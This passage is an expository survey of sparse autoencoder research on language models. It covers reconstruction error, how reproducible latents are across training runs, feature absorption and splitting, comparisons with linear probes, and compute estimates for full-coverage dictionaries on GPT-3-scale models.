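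Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper, wants tests like this to guide the field. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he proposes judging latents by whether researchers can replace their activations with the ones an explanation predicts without degrading the model. For circuits, he proposes causal scrubbing, which takes the activity that shouldn't matter according to the explanation and replaces it with activity from other inputs. He writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He doesn't say which metrics he means, and GPT-2's better-than-bigram result shows that a technique can score above zero on some versions of the substitution test.

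Explanations of single attention heads also score lower under stricter tests. The copy suppression account of GPT-2's head 10.7 explains 77 per cent of the head's effect when it specifies only what the head may write. According to the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the figure fell to between 30 and 40 per cent when the researchers also restricted the head's query to the part they thought mattered. Participants in the dialogue guessed that a program that did only induction would recover just 10 to 20 per cent of what a typical induction head contributes.

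### What the reconstruction misses

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, could consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn, or of something that no such dictionary can represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original vector, and split the error into two parts:

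linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

For example, suppose the vector is (a, b) and the dictionary has a latent for a but none for b. The reconstruction is (a, 0) and the error is (0, b), which is a linear function of the vector. A larger dictionary could add the missing latent. Now suppose the dictionary has a latent that reconstructs b correctly when b is above 1 and stays inactive otherwise. The error in the second number is then b when b is at most 1 and zero when b is above 1, which is not a linear function of the vector.

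Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, B predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error. The size of the error was easier to predict, usually with 70 to 95 per cent of its variation explained. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. These results don't show what the missing information means, because B takes the full original vector as its input.

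In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew from about 16,000 latents to a million, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, the fitted curve levels off with 18.6 per cent of the variance unexplained as the dictionary grows. Nonlinear error accounts for 12.2 of those percentage points. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and that the number of active latents stays the same. Allowing more active latents reduces the nonlinear error but lengthens each token's description.

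Further tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one dictionary. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower on automatic labelling. These differences are modest, and neither autoencoder did well.

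Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore also affects what the later layers compute.

Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active latents lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries on the previous layer's stream and on the attention and MLP outputs that feed into layer 20 each predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. The researchers concluded that larger dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of a model, and suggested replacing the sparsity penalty or adding a channel for information that is not sparse.

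## Controlled tests of whether the latents belong to the model

In the two-dimensional example, the four latents pointing right, left, up and down reconstructed every vector but did not match the model's three features. Researchers use controlled tests to check whether real dictionaries have the same fault.

### Training the dictionary twice

An autoencoder's weights start from random values. If its latents are the model's own units, the starting values shouldn't matter much, and two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should contain the same latents in a different order.

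To compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to pair up their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two latents with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For example, suppose dictionaries A and B have two latents each, with these cosines:

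| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A1 is closest to B1, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. A simpler method matches each latent to its closest counterpart, so A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1. On real dictionaries, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

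Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Chance matches are very unlikely to pass this test, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with any given latent.

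The first two dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared only 42 per cent of their latents. With nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts activate it, although its counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10. Shared latents had better labels on average, but any single training run misses many interpretable latents.

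Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90 per cent of latents shared, but used smaller ReLU dictionaries. In their own comparison on GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones, although TopK reconstructs GPT-2's vectors better.

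Counting latents may make the disagreement look worse than it is. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them span much the same subspaces in every run. Two runs might, for instance, describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, in which case the plane could belong to the model even though neither pair of axes does.

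Ghosh and colleagues studied how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. The model's loss with the reconstruction inserted hardly changed over that range, and scores for automatic labels sometimes got worse with more data. A researcher who checked only reconstruction and labels would therefore not see that the latents were still changing.

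*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder, which calculates all the activations in a single step even though the best activation for one latent depends on which overlapping latents are also active. The paper's method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each vector, it repeatedly adjusts the activations to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty, then recalculates the active latents' values without the penalty to undo shrinkage. During training, it also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

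Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of autoencoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, on Pythia 160M and on two image models. For each model they used three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, and trained every dictionary from three seeds. They then matched latents between seeds and measured the average cosine between matched decoder directions, and how closely the matched latents' activations rise and fall together. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations. The reported improvements imply averages of about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six autoencoder types. ConSDL's gain over the best autoencoder was smaller, at 1.9 per cent for directions and 13.3 per cent for activations.

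This improves reproducibility, but it slows training and has so far been shown only on small models. Reproducible results can also still be wrong. For example, principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same result every time but can't separate features in superposition.

### Changing the dictionary's size

No one knows how many features a model has, so researchers have to choose the number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters, using eight ReLU dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If the latents were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add any that were missing.

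Leask and colleagues inserted single latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the added latent duplicated it. A cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the nearest existing latent separated the two cases fairly well. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by this standard, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 resembled latents in the smallest dictionary.

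Some of these latents were narrower versions of an earlier latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Others resembled several earlier latents at once, as if the larger dictionary had merged them. Such merging can lower the training loss even when the model keeps the parts separate. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square as their sum. With one latent for each property, each has an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between the two needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. For three colours and three shapes, the loss is therefore lower if a dictionary with room for nine latents learns the nine combinations instead of the six basic properties.

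Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

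These parts account for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein, which the model might use as a unit. The experiment shows that latents can often be divided, but it does not show at which level GPT-2 divides them. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists.

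### A latent for S that misses "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a harmless case of splitting in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, where separate latents for tokens beginning with "L" and with "l" together cover the letter. It also reports a more serious problem, where a latent appears to represent a general property but stays inactive on some tokens that have it.

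Their experiments used prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's vector directly, to recognise each first letter, then looked for the latents most similar to the probe. In a layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It did well, with an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, of 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

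Another latent, 1085, responds to variants of the word "short". Its direction aligns with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as closely as latent 6510's does, but it is about five times as active on this token as 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" information. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the right letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the S component from its direction. Latent 1085 had therefore absorbed the information that "short" starts with S.

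The cause is the same as with the blue square. "Short" always starts with S, so one latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second occurred only with the first, the first feature's latent stopped activating whenever the second was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

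The team found absorption in every one of the several hundred dictionaries it tested for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing a dictionary's size or its number of active latents did not eliminate it. The letter latents missed many cases when few latents were active and gave more false alarms when many were. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data didn't reliably help either.

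Several newer designs are meant to handle such hierarchies. Matryoshka autoencoders train a nested series of dictionaries, so the smallest must describe the data using only general latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a dictionary with an explicit hierarchy, and measures absorption and splitting with first-letter tasks like those of Chanin and colleagues. It counts a letter as split if giving the classifier another latent raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. These tests are convenient because a word's first letter is easy to check. A latent that seems to mean "deception" might have similar gaps, which would be much harder to find.

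### Problems with known answers

Researchers can use artificial data to check directly whether a method finds the right directions. Choi and colleagues generated vectors of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 small, by adding about 60 directions chosen at random from a fixed set. When the set contained 3,072 directions, all equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average was 0.18, hardly better than random. The average for a ReLU autoencoder fell from 0.98 to 0.37. The autoencoders also did worse when some directions were much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real text.

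ConSDL recovered the planted directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of those directions, which is the main reason to treat agreement as evidence when a model's features are unknown. But the artificial vectors were constructed as sums of a few directions, and vectors from real models may not have that structure, particularly if some features are curved or occupy several dimensions. ConSDL's dictionaries also agreed less for real models than for artificial data.

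The indirect object task offers something close to a known answer inside GPT-2 small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced. They assumed that a head's output a depends on three attributes, the indirect object, the subject and which name comes first:

a ≈ average + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order)

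Each u is the average output over prompts with that attribute value, minus the average over all prompts. These vectors form a dictionary, called supervised because people chose its entries. To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, the experimenter subtracts u(object = Mary) and adds u(object = Anna). The edit is correct if the model then predicts the same next token as when the experimenter inserts the head outputs from a real sentence about Anna.

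Makelov and colleagues found that such edits worked well, and used them as a standard for judging autoencoders. With an autoencoder, the experimenter could remove one latent and add another. The team also measured how much of the vector each edit removed, because a dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise succeed by replacing all the attributes at once, without separating them.

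Standard ReLU autoencoders did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders and gated autoencoders, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were competitive with it. They did best when the experimenter could choose any latents that suited the edit, and somewhat less well when the latents had to be chosen by what they responded to. Autoencoders with fixed random decoder directions did much worse, so learning the directions helped. The study's 2024 version had concluded that autoencoders controlled the model less well than supervised dictionaries, and the improvement since then comes from the TopK and gated types.

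However, all the successful dictionaries were trained only on indirect object sentences, and the researchers set the TopK version to use three latents per vector, the same as the number of attributes. Standard dictionaries trained on ordinary web text did even worse at editing, and their reconstructions did not preserve the model's performance on the task. This result matters more for disentangling GPT-2 as a whole, because nobody can train a separate dictionary for every task the model might perform. Autoencoders also tended to split one attribute value among many latents, and to miss an attribute if another had a slightly larger effect on the vector.

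### Random weights and the limits of labels

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any method for finding learned features should find none in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on such transformers and found that automated interpretability metrics did not distinguish random transformers from trained ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

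This is possible because an untrained transformer still passes on information about its input. Each token starts with its own embedding, and the random layers scramble the vectors without making them identical. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that is active on "Monday", and a language model can label it correctly. That latent reflects a regularity in the text rather than something the network learned to compute, so a high labelling score for a GPT-2 dictionary is weak evidence that the latents belong to GPT-2. The result doesn't affect substitution tests in the same way, since a random model has no performance to preserve.

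In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) propose judging latents by the model's weights instead of by example texts. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding to see which tokens the latent makes more likely. The latent passes if the top ten tokens are spelled similarly, have similar embeddings, and receive most of the effect. One passing latent, from Gemma 2 9B, makes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" more likely.

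On average, 24 per cent of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in the 9B version. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the latents in one chosen layer passed each part of the test. Differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents had a clear effect on output tokens, but over half of those in the last layer did. When Liu and Deng compared encoder directions with the embeddings of input tokens, early latents often passed but later ones hardly ever did.

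To check that these effects are real, the researchers switched off 100 latents per layer that had passed the test in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they switched off a latent of matched size that had failed. Switching off the passing latent changed its token's score more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones.

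This test provides better evidence of what a latent does than a description of when it is active, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the latent as a unit. Any direction that points towards the unembedding of "trust" will raise the score of "trust", regardless of how the direction was chosen. The test also provides little evidence about the latents that failed it, some of which may affect which positions attention heads attend to.

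### A few very large activations

Another way to find the latents that matter is to switch them off one by one and rank them by how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with 3,072 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, using different seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. One would expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible, because the model's behaviour depends on them.

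The cause is a small number of extremely large values that GPT-2's early layers write at certain tokens, which make later heads attend to those tokens. As a result, 97 per cent of the variance in this layer lies along a single direction. A dictionary can represent a large component along one direction in many ways. For example, one latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10 reproduces the component (10, 0). Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25, also reproduce it because their second coordinates cancel. TopK penalizes neither solution as long as there are latents to spare, so each seed leads to a different one.

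Switching off the first latent of the pair leaves (5, −3.75). The model loses half of the large component and also gets a false value of −3.75 in the second number. Delisle and Tan tested which of these errors raises the loss by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2 and three other models, this produced 88 to 100 per cent of the rise in loss caused by removing the whole latent. The latents therefore rank as important mostly because removing one stops the others from cancelling out.

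An L1 penalty avoids the problem because it is lower for the first solution, where the activations add up to 10, than for the second, where they add up to 12.5. The table shows how many of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the number for each token, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

| Model | Variance along one direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
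|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The large values also distort variance explained. In GPT-2, a dictionary that captures only the dominant direction already explains 97 per cent of the variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.6 per cent, but the missing 0.4 points came almost entirely from the 3 per cent outside the dominant direction, so they missed about 13 per cent of the variance there. In Qwen 2.5 7B, explaining 99.96 per cent of the total variance still left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

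Delisle and Tan's remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, and the reconstructions improved. For an existing dictionary, excluding from the ranking the few latents aligned with that direction has much the same effect. Dictionaries that rescale each vector before encoding it, like OpenAI's for GPT-2, largely avoid the distortion of variance explained.

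The dictionaries as a whole were still not reproducible after the correction. Depending on the model, between 44 and 68 per cent of all latents recurred in another run, much as before. The top latents were also still not very useful for controlling GPT-2. The team tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 most important latents, without affecting that preference when only another noun changed. Excluding the misleading latents raised the success rate from zero to 9 per cent. The team trained its dictionaries on only 5 million tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's, so longer training might change these figures.

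### Latents compared with simple probes

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, they should be good at detecting those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It compared a classifier trained on the vectors of Gemma 2 9B with one trained on the latents from an autoencoder. The classifier on latents did no better, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled (results summarised in Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The latents should have helped most when examples were scarce, because a classifier that starts from the right concepts has less to learn.

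Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Wu and colleagues that tested an autoencoder on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making the model write about them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to such results by giving autoencoders lower priority.

For GPT-2 small, Choi and colleagues ran the same 113 tasks with only one or five latents from each dictionary. The best dictionary types scored 0.75 with one latent and 0.80 with five, where chance is 0.5. ConSDL scored 0.74 and 0.79, so its more reproducible latents were no better at isolating these concepts.

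Losing to a probe doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, so a classifier on latents starts at a disadvantage. The concepts in the tests also come from people, and a model might answer questions about basketball players without having a feature for them. But the results do remove one possible argument for the latents, which showed no advantage that would require them to be the model's own.

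Peng and colleagues argue that these tests don't measure what autoencoders are good for. Detecting or steering a concept requires someone to name it first, and many other tools can handle named concepts. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder produces a list of concepts that nobody specified in advance, which researchers can search for ones that answer their question. In one of the paper's examples, latents from news headlines suggest which topics and styles attract readers.

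Someone studying headlines can check an idea suggested by a latent against new headlines, even if the latent isn't a unit of any model. But a claim about how GPT-2 works needs an experiment on GPT-2. Latent 17,491 seemed to explain the model's mistakes with "the keys" until researchers switched it off and the explanation failed. It is even harder to interpret a dictionary that has no latent for a concept. The model may lack the feature, or another seed or a larger dictionary might have found it.

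## Sparse autoencoders on models of GPT-3's size and larger

Most of the dictionaries described so far have tens of thousands of latents and come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. AI companies have trained dictionaries with millions of latents on much larger models, but usually on a single layer. Disentangling GPT-3 even in the weakest sense, which requires only that the latents be mostly readable, would take a dictionary for each of its 96 layers. The resources needed per layer therefore matter as much as the size of the largest dictionary.

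### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three sparse autoencoders that Anthropic trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. Anthropic doesn't disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't compare it with GPT-3's. The autoencoders have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents are active on a token on average, and together these explain at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations at that layer.

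One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, and some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic trained the dictionary only on text. To test this latent and three others, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each label. It rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the labels. The team had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about the other 34 million.

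Many of those other latents are dead. The share of dead latents was about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million working latents. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, has 16 million latents, but only 7 per cent are dead, so it has more working latents than Anthropic's largest.

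Gao and colleagues found more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, including some that respond to the same concept in several languages and some that respond to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they wrote that many latents, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic on randomly chosen activations. They thought better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might fix this.

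### Every layer of smaller models

Google DeepMind has concentrated on covering whole models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active latents. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The project used more than 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Even so, it has million-latent dictionaries for only three layers of each model, and it covers only three of the 46 layers in Gemma 2 27B.

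The successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind announced it on 19 December 2025, reporting over a trillion trained parameters in total and calling it, to its knowledge, the largest open release of its kind by an AI lab. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, but only four layers per model have one with a million (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025).

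Some releases cover newer models. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* provides dictionaries for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents each. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen-Scope for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Qwen-Scope includes a dictionary of about 128,000 latents for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active on any token.

Goodfire has worked on larger open models, apparently one layer at a time. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* accompanied one release, and in 2025 the company published dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire used the latents to steer the model's written reasoning as it ran, but doesn't say how many latents the dictionary has.

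| Model | Parameters | Layers covered | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | 1 | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 1 | 16 million |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.6 and 9 billion | all | 16,000 to 131,000; a million at three layers |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | all | 16,000 and 256,000; a million at four layers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 60, all | 43,008 |
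| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | 1 | undisclosed |

No published set of sparse autoencoders appears to cover every layer of an open model with around 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. The largest models with full coverage have about 30 billion parameters.

### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained many TopK dictionaries on GPT-4, varying the total number of latents n and the number active per token k. They fitted a formula to the share of variance that the reconstructions leave unexplained:

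error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a fixed k this is much simpler. With 32 active latents it becomes

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

A larger dictionary shrinks the first term but not the second, which doesn't depend on n. The table applies the full formula to several sizes.

| Latents | Unexplained variance, k = 32 | Unexplained variance, k = 128 |
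|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 17 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1.07 billion | 25% | 20% |
| constant term alone | 20% | 18% |

The row for a billion latents is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Even the 16-million-latent dictionary is not part of the main series, because OpenAI lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped falling.

Further reductions in error take much more compute well before the error reaches the constant. With 32 active latents, halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows as n^1.65. Going from 17 million latents to a billion would take about 950 times the compute and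 reduce the unexplained variance by five percentage points.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for the lowest loss at each amount of compute, without waiting for the error to level off. They found that the loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found a similar trend on GPT-4 but had doubts about using it to plan training. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute is a sensible goal for a language model, which is trained for its predictions, but a dictionary is trained for its latents, and a larger one can get a lower error just because it has more latents to choose from.

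The OpenAI team did not expect the formula to need a constant term, because a large enough dictionary could in principle reduce the error to zero. It could have a latent for every possible direction of the vector, so that one active latent would reproduce any input perfectly, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. However, the formula fitted the data much worse without the constant.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix more structured parts with less structured ones. They tested the extreme case, with no structure at all, by training dictionaries on random vectors of 768 numbers. The error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small's activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small but 33 million times as many for noise. A part of the error that shrinks so slowly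 looks constant over any range of sizes that anyone could test. Engels and colleagues' curve for Gemma 2 9B levelled off in a similar way.

The noise-like part need not be noise to the model, since it could include features that occupy several dimensions.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Unexplained variance doesn't show which concepts a dictionary lacks, so Templeton and colleagues checked for concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

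The missing concepts tend to be rare. The team took lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often each name occurs in the training text, and checked whether it had its own latent. Common names nearly always did, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million working latents, that is somewhat less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

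A simple model of training gives the same relationship. A latent for one concept lowers the average loss by roughly the concept's frequency times the error the latent removes on each occurrence. If all latents remove similar amounts of error per occurrence, a dictionary with n latents will cover the n most frequent concepts. The r-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r. If concepts follow the same pattern, the rarest one in the dictionary will have a frequency proportional to 1/n.

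GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once per billion tokens appeared about 300 times in its training data, which may well have been enough for the model to learn something about it. A dictionary with a million latents would have separate latents only for concepts that appeared around 300,000 times or more. Much of GPT-3's factual knowledge probably involves concepts rarer than that.

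A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. The dictionary might represent a London borough by combining latents for London, local government and part of the name's spelling. A reader could find this combination more informative than a single label. But someone searching the dictionary for that borough wouldn't find a single latent for it, and the combination might not distinguish it from neighbouring boroughs.

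Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also split and merge existing latents, so a billion latents would not necessarily correspond to a billion concepts. The rule for names of elements and foods might not hold for abstract features, whose frequency is much harder to count.

### A budget for GPT-3

The following budget is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. It covers one residual-stream dictionary for each layer of GPT-3, with 2²⁰ (about a million) latents per dictionary. Each dictionary is trained on 16 billion tokens, the same number Google DeepMind used for its million-latent Gemma 2 dictionaries.

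1. The encoder and decoder each have 12,288 × 2²⁰ weights, so one dictionary has 25.8 billion.
2. At six FLOP per weight per token, training it on 16 billion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.
3. Dictionaries for all 96 layers take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, so training a full set of million-latent dictionaries would take about three-quarters as much compute. The dictionaries would have 2.5 trillion weights in total, 14 times as many as GPT-3. Running GPT-3 on the 16 billion tokens to obtain the vectors adds about 2 per cent to the dictionaries' compute, if one run supplies them for every layer.

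The method can be checked against Gemma Scope's reported compute total, which is more than 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Applying the same rule to every dictionary in Gemma Scope's main release, with an average of five sparsity settings for each, gives a similar total of about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The budget changes a great deal with the plan.

| Plan for all 96 layers | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3's training |
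|---|---|---|
| a million latents, 16 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
| the same at three locations per layer, with five sparsity settings | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| 17 million latents, 40 billion tokens | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 30 |
| a billion latents, 16 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 770 |
| a billion latents, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 70,000 |

The second plan resembles Gemma Scope, and the third gives every layer a dictionary like OpenAI's for GPT-4. Training a billion latents per layer would take about a thousand times more compute than training a million, and the total would be near the largest published estimates for training any language model. That is probably too low, because a concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur only 16 times in 16 billion tokens. The last row therefore increases the number of tokens in line with OpenAI's n^0.65 trend. Gao and colleagues note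 that this trend must eventually break down, since each latent would otherwise train on fewer and fewer examples as dictionaries grow.

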